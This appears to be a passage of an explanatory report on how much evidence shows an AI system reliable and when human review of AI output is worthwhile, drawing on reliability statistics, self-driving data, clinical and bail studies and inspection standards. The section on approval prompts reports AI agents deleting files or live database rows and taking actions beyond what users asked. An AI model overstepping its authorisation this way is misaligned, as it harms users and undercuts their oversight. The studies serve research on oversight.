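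A supplier's success with earlier versions is limited evidence that the next one will succeed. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed in all *n* attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the last four versions of the insurer's AI all met its standard, the probability that the fifth will is 5/6, or 83%. They think even this is probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way.

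A change in the work can also raise the error rate, even if the AI stays the same. Suppose the AI makes mistakes only in letters about garages, and gets 10% of those wrong. In an ordinary month, 5% of letters are about garages, so the overall error rate is 0.5%. After a big storm, 40% of letters are about garages, and the error rate rises to 4%.

A clean record from before the storm would have given little warning, because only about 18 of the 352 checked letters would have been about garages. Even if all 18 were correct, the insurer could conclude only that the error rate for garages was below about 15%. An insurer that worries about a particular kind of letter has to check enough letters of that kind.

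A record can be clean because the case that would cause a failure hasn't come up yet. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would work for 35,040 hours, through 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

### Errors that come in batches

The rule of three also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the AI writes letters in batches of 100, using one policy document for each batch, so that an outdated document makes all 100 letters wrong. Reviewers read three whole batches and find all 300 letters correct.

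If the letters were independent, the error rate would almost certainly be below 1%. But the reviewers have effectively made only three observations, one for each document, and the exact formula with *k* = 3 gives an upper bound of 63%. Even if one batch in ten were bad, three batches chosen at random would all be good 73% of the time. Reading one letter from each of 300 batches would take no longer and would support the 1% claim.

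Failures cluster for several reasons. Salako and Zhao mention that difficult inputs often arrive together, as when a self-driving car meets a sudden change in driving conditions. One failure can also corrupt a program's internal state and cause more failures.

### Common small errors and rare serious ones

A record long enough to show how often small errors happen can be far too short to show how often serious ones do. Suppose the insurer can tolerate minor mistakes in 1% of letters, but no more than one letter in 100,000 that wrongly tells a family they have no cover after a house fire. Reviewers can test the first requirement with 300 clean letters, but the second takes 300,000, so they would have to read every letter with perfect attention for 30 months.

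Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the US research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
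|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row applies the rule of three again. A car that has gone 1.6 million miles without a crash has probably matched human drivers on crashes, but it has covered less than 1% of the distance needed to say the same about deaths. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, advise against basing safety claims on the trend in how often a human has to take over, even though takeovers are more common than deaths and might seem a way to estimate the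 death rate.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not prove cars safe before companies sold them. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks, but that would mean putting 10,000 cars on public roads before they had been shown to be safe.

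### A billion hours without a failure

Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar conclusion about software more than 20 years earlier. Civil aircraft had to average less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude after a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

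*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Someone would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid this. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures was 289 units of running time after 40 fixes and 1,054 after 130. Testing for nearly 12 times as long made the program less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones left for later testing hardly ever appear.

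They advised designing systems so that no single program has to be so reliable. They cited guidance for the UK nuclear industry that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. An insurer can follow the same advice by keeping a person or a separate check on the few letters that could ruin someone.

### Letting other evidence count

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible error rate, and few people can justify so much detail. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the error rate is below this target." The method then uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the least favorable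 answer.

Suppose earlier tests have made the insurer 90% confident that its AI is wrong at most 0.085% of the time, a tenth of the break-even rate. The worst case assigns the remaining 10% to an error rate just above 0.85%, because an AI that is barely too bad is the hardest to detect. An AI at the target rate would produce 98 correct letters in a row 92% of the time, and one that is barely too bad would do so 43% of the time. After 98 correct letters, the insurer's confidence that the AI is below break-even rises from 90% to 95%, so it needs 98 letters instead of 352. If it had started with only 10% confidence in the target, it would need about 670 to reach 95%.

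Zhao and colleagues applied this method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Someone who is already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Someone who starts only 10% confident that the car is 100 times safer needs 476 million.

The method can also handle updates. Suppose the old version of the car has completed those 69 million miles, and engineers are 99% confident that the new one is no worse. The new version then needs another 19 million miles without a death. If they are only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because engineers had strong evidence about the old version before it went on the road, but have only a comparison for the new one.

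The reduction in required miles disappears once the record includes failures. With 43 deaths in the record, showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 79 billion miles by the conservative method, compared with about 5 billion by the standard one. No clean record, however long, can support a claim stronger than the assessor's initial target.

### How far to trust the starting point

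Most of the reduction in testing comes from the initial confidence, so someone has to justify that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. An insurer that relies on its supplier's sales material has no comparable basis for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that people often made strong claims for software development methods without much evidence.

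Small differences in what the assessor specifies also matter. Salako and Muhammad considered a claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 tasks correctly. An assessor who treats every failure rate as equally likely before testing needs 4,602 clean tests. One who specifies those beliefs only roughly, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs 46,861. Salako and Muhammad describe this method's caution as relative, because which beliefs are most cautious depends on the claim and the test results.

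Daniels and Tudor have a more basic objection to statistical estimates of software reliability in general. They deny that most programs have the same chance of failing each time they run. One of their examples is a program that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run because its counter overflows. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical estimates for software, but the aviation standard DO-178C does not.

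In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replied that their examples violate the conditions for using the statistical model. Littlewood and Strigini also published a critical response. Ladkin's reply defends the mathematics, but it may not help a manager much, because someone who watches the counter program succeed 65,535 times can't tell from those successes that the conditions don't hold. They would have to look inside the program, or know enough about the work to test it on unusual cases.

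### The cost of waiting for proof

Demanding proof can do harm if the AI is already better than what it would replace. Kalra and Paddock point out that a test can fail to show that a car is safer even when it is, and that people will then keep dying in crashes the car could have prevented. If self-driving cars had been 20% safer than human drivers and had done all the driving in the United States in 2013, they would have prevented about 6,500 of that year's 32,719 road deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a later argument by Kalra and David Groves against waiting for near-perfect cars.

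The argument is strongest when there is already good reason to think the AI is better, but a short record may leave that uncertain. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, and rules that regulators can revise as evidence comes in. Widespread use can produce that evidence quickly. It would take 100 test cars 500 years to drive 11 billion miles, but drivers across the United States cover that distance in less than two days.

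In an office, it is often much easier to show that an AI beats the alternative than to show that it is nearly perfect. If the insurer's staff get 3% of letters wrong working unaided, about 100 careful reviews that find no errors are enough to show that the AI does better. If the AI's true error rate is 1%, each month of delay means 200 more wrong drafts.

But this is a reason to start using the AI, not to stop reading its letters. Reviewing the letters before they go out lets through 20 wrong ones a month, compared with 100 if they are sent unread. The insurer can use the AI from the first day and build up its record while people still check the letters.

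## Can thorough human review of reliable AI output be wasteful or harmful?

Having people review every letter while the insurer's AI builds up a record takes time they could spend on something else, and reviewers can add mistakes as well as remove them. The five main arguments against thorough review are much stronger for some kinds of work than for others.

### Reviewers could be doing something else

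The insurer's reviewers spend 1,000 hours a month reading 10,000 letters at six minutes each, and they catch 80 errors, or one every 12.5 hours. If the AI improved until only one letter in 1,000 was wrong, they would catch eight errors a month, or one every 125 hours.

The reviewers could use the same 1,000 hours to make 2,000 half-hour calls to customers whose claims have stalled. If one call in 100 did as much good as correcting a wrong letter, the calls would equal 20 corrections, while full review of the improved AI would produce eight. An insurer that still read every letter would be neglecting customers it could help more.

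The calculation only works if the hours go to customers. An insurer that cuts review to save money will probably employ fewer people and make no extra calls. The calculation also treats all corrections as equal. If one of the eight letters would have wrongly told a family that their policy didn't cover a house fire, 20 helpful calls might not make up for it.

AI assistance can also make review faster without making it less accurate. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the other side by default, but someone should first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps people do this. In 204 paired comparisons, people with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took less time. Their accuracy improved on both major and minor errors.

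### Reviewers change right answers to wrong ones

Reviewers who can correct letters can also introduce errors. Suppose the insurer's reviewers fix 80 of the 100 wrong letters but make mistakes in 1% of the 9,900 correct ones. That leaves 20 wrong letters and adds 99 more, so 119 wrong letters go out, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed them.

Review adds more errors than it removes if reviewers spoil more than about 0.8% of the correct letters. This limit falls as the AI becomes more accurate, to about 0.08% if it gets only one letter in 1,000 wrong.

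Experiments suggest that such review can do harm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

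The average combines two opposite results. Adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but the combination beat both when the person was better. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and an AI 73% of the time, but together they spotted only 69%. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

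In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read old chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI developed in 2019. The AI agreed with a panel of senior radiologists more closely than 78% of the participants did, but seeing its predictions did not improve the participants' average accuracy. Very confident predictions helped them, while uncertain ones made them less accurate.

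The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but they also treated its prediction as an independent opinion, although both had looked at the same image. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray triples the odds, raising the probability to 25%. A radiologist who triples the odds again because the AI noticed the same shadow will wrongly arrive at 50%. After allowing for the cost of radiologists' time, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues concluded that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

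*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied real decisions by bail judges in a large US city. An algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial, and judges could override it. The overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm and releasing the same share of people. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance.

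### What a reviewer knows that the AI doesn't

The strongest argument for human review in the same studies is that people can have information the AI lacks. The AI in the radiology experiment had not seen the patients' clinical histories, and radiologists became more accurate when they saw them. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm also seem to have used information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than the less accurate judges to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less weight to demographic factors such as race.

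A reviewer who overrides the AI because of new information, rather than a hunch, could well spoil far fewer than 1% of good letters. For example, a claims reviewer may know that a customer phoned yesterday to add the garage to the policy, or may find an exclusion that the AI missed. Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis did not test this kind of review. In about 85% of the results, people chose among fixed options, and the analysis could include only tasks that a person and an AI could each do alone.

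Counting errors also ignores how serious they are. If the 99 spoiled letters contained only small slips, and the 80 corrected ones included two wrongful refusals after a fire, review would have increased the number of errors but reduced the harm. In the bail study, however, Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only new violent crimes, so the judges' overrides apparently didn't protect people from the worst outcomes either.

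### Tests with newer AI

The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyze results from 420 newer papers. People working with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a test of the AI alone, so the 0.35 figure depends on a small and possibly unusual part of the research.

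Three medical studies give more concrete examples. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) asked 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases. *From Tool to Teammate* had 70 clinicians work through diagnostic problems. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources.

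| Study | Accuracy without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | About 87% |

The last figure is a rough calculation from 192 of the 320 questions, and the gap between doctors with AI and AI alone in *From Tool to Teammate* could be due to chance. Still, a hospital that cared only about the average score on such cases would probably do best to let the AI answer alone. In the kidney trial, the AI (GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken) gave the right diagnosis in 178 cases that doctors had first got wrong, but the doctors corrected only 85 of them.

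But the kidney cases left little for a doctor to add, because they contained tidy information about a single diagnosis, with no patient to question or examine. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical research in which language models beat the human group in only a third of head-to-head comparisons. The models won less often when the task was more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

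The doctors also stopped some of the AI's mistakes. In 48 cases in the skin study, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them. Doctors rejected the wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. A reviewer is therefore likely to miss a mistake that comes with a convincing reference, even if the reviewer's average score has gone up.

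Accuracy scores like these count a missed emergency the same as a missed rash. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a test based on real emergency visits for chest pain, counts dangerous missed diagnoses separately. Four emergency physicians working without AI had a dangerous-miss rate of 33.6%, and four of the AI models did worse. But the individual physicians, who were using unfamiliar software, ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%, a wider spread than among the models. Given that spread, adding a doctor could make an AI safer or less safe, depending on the doctor.

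Reviewers who help now might make results worse once the AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who double-count information they share with the AI, as the radiologists did. In the model, above some level of ability, the AI always does better alone. If the two rely on nearly the same information, that level is the person's own ability. It is higher if they share less, and teaching people not to double-count raises it further. The model covers only average performance, so it doesn't show whether someone should still look for rare disasters.

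### Waiting for a reviewer can hurt people

Suppose the insurer's nine reviewers can read 540 letters a day in total, and its AI normally drafts 500. A storm brings 2,000 extra letters at once. The reviewers can clear only 40 of these a day on top of their normal work, so the insurer needs 50 working days to catch up. At first, each new letter waits nearly four days for a reviewer, although the AI wrote it within minutes.

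A family waiting to hear whether the insurer will pay for a hotel might reasonably prefer an immediate answer with a 1% chance of error to waiting for human review. In medicine, a delay can be fatal if, for example, a scan showing bleeding in the brain sits in a queue. Critics can fairly object that organizations record the errors reviewers catch but seldom record the harm people suffer while they wait.

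Often the organization can change the order of review instead of skipping it. The insurer could immediately send letters that only ask for photographs, and have reviewers read refusals first. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes AI tools that alert doctors to images needing urgent attention. A doctor still reads the flagged scans, but sooner. However, an urgent scan that the AI fails to flag may wait longer than it would have in an ordinary queue.

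Researchers have measured how long doctors take with AI more often than what happens to waiting patients. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but needed more time. The kidney trial found no difference in time. Neither result shows how often patients are harmed by waiting for a reviewer, or how that harm compares with the severe errors that reviewers prevent.

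The case for skipping review is strongest when waiting is dangerous and a mistake is easy to undo. A refusal of insurance cover usually meets neither condition, since a day's wait does limited harm and a wrong decision may stand because the customer never challenges it.

### Constant approval requests wear people out

Because of approval fatigue, asking people about every action an AI agent takes could make them less likely to stop the few that matter.

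*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script also allows any code hidden in the script to run.

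Anthropic has used this kind of evidence to argue against requiring people to approve every action. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes the company's researchers, who wrote that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits." They want to focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic also recommends more monitoring of AI systems after release.

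Anthropic, which sells these agents and so benefits from lighter rules, has published some evidence about severe errors. It had an AI model grade the harm in coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode, where an AI checks the agent's actions. Flagged sessions aren't typical, though, and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

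Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that manual approval would have added little as a backup to the AI check. The AI check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. The testers seem to have had particular trouble with the commands the AI missed, which are the ones a backup needs to catch.

The fatigue argument depends on people reading more carefully when they get fewer prompts, and one experiment casts doubt on that. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved every action individually. Others first set rules for kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things.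 Each rule told the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people with rules blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action. Most had told the agent to ask, then approved the action when it did. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that got through under the rules.

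Yan's experiment suggests that giving people fewer prompts to review isn't enough. But eighteen prompts are too few to wear anyone out, so it doesn't show that fatigue is harmless over hundreds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may come from habit or pressure to deliver as well as fatigue. Someone with a deadline in an hour may approve the only prompt of the day without reading it. Anthropic's finding that users accept 93% of prompts doesn't show which of these explanations is right (see "Is human review of AI-written code getting thinner?").

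The study proposes that prompts show whether the user could undo an action. An agent could then ask before permanent deletions and make easily reversible changes without asking. This would reduce the number of prompts while keeping the checks most likely to prevent a severe error, if the agent can tell the two kinds of action apart.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

Weak review may be worse than none if it persuades people to trust a system they would otherwise have questioned. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies justify using faulty algorithms.

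Time is one obstacle. In a later interview, reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green noted that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. Overseers can also fail to learn from evidence they have seen. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly labelled as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The physicians struggled to learn from the treatment results, which contradicted the labels.

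Someone who was unlikely to prevent a failure may still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over the system, and this protects the system's reputation.

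An insurer could easily set up a review process that blames reviewers for errors they had too little time to catch. Suppose it gives them two minutes per letter, and at that pace they miss 60% of errors. When a wrongful refusal gets through, the company says an employee approved it and disciplines the employee. That customer is no better off for the review, and the manager who set the pace escapes attention.

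The Uber crash in Tempe only partly fits the idea. Uber's poor oversight contributed to the crash, but the operator had some control and could probably have avoided it or made it less severe by watching the road.

Blame can also shift from the human to the algorithm. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, bail judges made 30% to 40% more lenient decisions in borderline cases. A likely reason is that judges expect less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it.

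The false-assurance argument gives organizations a good reason to stop advertising weak review as a safeguard. It doesn't show that customers would be safer without the review, since even reviewers who miss 60% of errors stop 40 of the insurer's 100 wrong letters. Green and Elish are mainly concerned with who has power over a system and who answers for it, and they did not set out to measure how many severe errors reviewers prevent.

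Green's remedy is stricter than removing the reviewer. He would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it. If nobody can oversee a system that decides who gets benefits, that may be a reason not to use it. A manager who wants to keep the AI and drop the reviewers therefore can't rely on Green's evidence alone, and would also have to show that the AI is safe enough without human review.

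### Less review or better review?

Poor results could mean that people should stop reviewing, or that they need better tools. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), a team led from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, tried giving better tools to people checking a web-browsing agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports their three studies, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

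In the first study, participants could read a trace, a record of the agent's steps and its stated reasons for them. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this small detail in the long trace, and none of them found the right answer.

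The second study compared summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary came with different tasks, so the gap may not be due to the summaries alone. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

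The researchers then built a display around the list and linked each item to the evidence in the trace. The new display seems to have saved time but made some mistakes more convincing. Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds, down from 271 with the ordinary display. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 73%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

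The court tool improved speed and accuracy without significantly raising people's confidence. One possible reason is that court staff were checking documents against fixed legal requirements. The people checking the web agent also had to notice assumptions that the task didn't state, such as whether the family lived in Washington State and could get a resident's discount.

Reviewers have to fix errors as well as find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra effort. An insurer that makes reviewers fill in a long form whenever they change a draft may discourage useful corrections as well as careless ones.

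Reducing poor review is better than trying to improve it when reviewers know nothing that the AI doesn't, do the task worse than the AI, and are looking for errors that do little harm. A clearer display can't give them information they lack. If reviewers do have other information, or if a single error could ruin someone, it is better to improve the review.

In many organizations, thorough review is useful for some parts of a task and wasteful or harmful for others. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the work. This comparison was exploratory and doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. Mammography programs and legal teams have tried their own ways of dividing the work (see "How have organizations reduced checking on purpose?"). The insurer could have reviewers check each decision about cover against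 the policy and leave the AI's wording alone. Reviewers would then have fewer chances to make a good letter worse, and more time to look for mistakes that could cause a family to lose its home.

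## How have organizations reduced checking on purpose?

Some organizations have deliberately cut human checking under written rules. Factories inspect fewer items, clinics in a Swedish breast-screening trial dropped the second reader for most scans, and trial lawyers leave most documents unread. Utah is letting physicians review some AI prescriptions after patients receive them instead of before.

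### Factory batches

The US military buys many goods in batches too large to inspect in full. For decades its inspectors followed the standard MIL-STD-105, whose last version is the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). They took a random sample from each batch and rejected the batch if the sample contained too many defective items. They started with "normal" inspection. "Reduced" inspection used smaller samples, and "tightened" inspection made a batch harder to pass.

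| Switch | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to reduced | At least the last ten batches passed normal inspection, their samples contained no more than a set total of defects, production is steady, *and* someone in charge wants the reduction |
| Reduced to normal | A batch fails, *or* a sample gives a borderline result, *or* production becomes irregular, *or* other conditions justify it |
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail out of five or fewer in a row |
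| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Tightened to a full stop | Five batches in total fail during tightened inspection |

After sampling stops completely, it can resume only when the supplier has corrected the problem, and it resumes at the tightened level. A later military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, also requires the supplier to correct the cause of the defects before inspectors return from tightened to normal inspection.

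The international standard, ISO 2859-1, has nearly the same rules. The main difference is that good batches earn points, and reduced inspection requires a score of at least 30, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. Both standards require tightening but make loosening optional. ISO (1999) describes the tighter checks as protection for the consumer and the lighter ones as an incentive that the responsible authority may offer.

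The US standard also covers records and administrative procedures, so the insurer could use it. Suppose each day's 500 letters form a batch. Under normal inspection, reviewers read 50 letters and pass the batch if no more than one is wrong. Under tightened inspection, they read 80 and still allow only one. Under reduced inspection, they read 20. If one is wrong, they pass the batch but return to normal inspection the next day. If two or more are wrong, the batch fails. The insurer can move to reduced inspection only if the samples from ten days contain at most two wrong letters.

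| Day | Inspection | Wrong letters in the sample | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Normal | 2 in total, on different days | All pass, so reduced inspection starts |
| 11–14 | Reduced | 0 | All pass |
| 15 | Reduced | 1 | Passes, but normal inspection returns |
| 16 | Normal | 3 | Fails |
| 17 | Normal | 1 | Passes |
| 18 | Normal | 2 | Fails, the second failure in three days, so tightened inspection starts |
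| 19–23 | Tightened | No more than 1 a day | All pass, so normal inspection returns |

The insurer needed ten good days to qualify for reduced inspection, which it lost after one wrong letter. It can't return to reduced inspection before day 34.

An AI that gets 1% of letters wrong has only about a 12% chance of qualifying for reduced inspection in its first ten days, while one that gets 0.2% wrong has about a 90% chance. These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 40%, the first AI's chance rises to about 65%. The switching rules include no test of the reviewers, so an AI can qualify for reduced inspection because its reviewers are careless.

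Factories can go further with skip-lot sampling, in which inspectors skip some batches entirely. Quality Magazine lists it among the options in the latest edition of the ISO standard. In a simple version, inspectors check every batch until a set number in a row have passed, and then check only a random fraction, such as one in four. If one of those fails, they go back to checking every batch.

Skipping batches can delay the discovery of a drop in quality. Suppose an update raises the AI's error rate to 5%. Reviewers who read 20 letters every day would find at least one error on 64% of days, so they would probably return to normal inspection within a day or two. If they read 50 letters on one day in four, a batch would fail on about 18% of days, and the first failure would take five or six days on average.

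The US standard applies the switching rules separately to each class of defect. An insurer could therefore sample lightly for clumsy wording while keeping tightened inspection for wrongful refusals. But the standard's sampling plans are unsuitable for defect rates below 0.01%, so the insurer could not use them to enforce a limit of one wrongful refusal in 100,000 letters (0.001%).

### One radiologist or two

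In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether one radiologist with help from an AI would be enough for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard two readings.

In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read scans with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, Lund University says. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. That means about 110 readings per 100 scans instead of 200, close to the 44% cut in reading workload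 that the trial reported.

In an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion*. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was reassuring evidence that detection had not fallen. The table gives the later results, with detection figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and the rest from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

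| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan. Unlike many of the insurer's wrongful refusals, these cancers are discovered without any further check.

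The researchers had decided in advance that the AI group could have up to 20% more interval cancers before they would call it worse. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore narrowly met its target but did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was statistically significant. Sensitivity can rise if screening finds extra cancers that would never have harmed anyone. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

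The AI group in MASAI lost most of its second readings but also gained software that pointed to suspicious areas, which limits what the trial shows about dropping a check. The software may have more than made up for real harm from having fewer second readings. If so, a clinic that dropped the second reader and had less capable software could do worse than the standard method.

The trial also can't show what will happen after years of routine use. Its radiologists had trained and worked in a system with two readers. Single readers might come to rely on the software's marks, as the Polish endoscopists may have done, or the supplier might change the software. Radiologists who used AI also found more cancers in Denmark's national program and a large German study, but neither comparison was randomized. Higher detection soon after radiologists start using AI also doesn't show that they will stay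 alert.

A high risk score automatically brings back the second reader, but only for that woman's scan. The trial had no rule for routine programs to restore two readers for everyone if interval cancers rose, and a program might have trouble detecting the rise. A program that screens 50,000 women should expect about 78 interval cancers at the trial's rate. A 20% increase would bring the total to about 93, but counts of this size often vary by nine or so by chance. The program would also wait up to two years for the figures.

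### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah temporarily exempts companies from some state rules so that they can test AI. One exemption lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The service has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from approved topical treatments and that the pilot excludes severe acne. Dermatologists, other physicians and state officials reviewed the plan before approval. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases.

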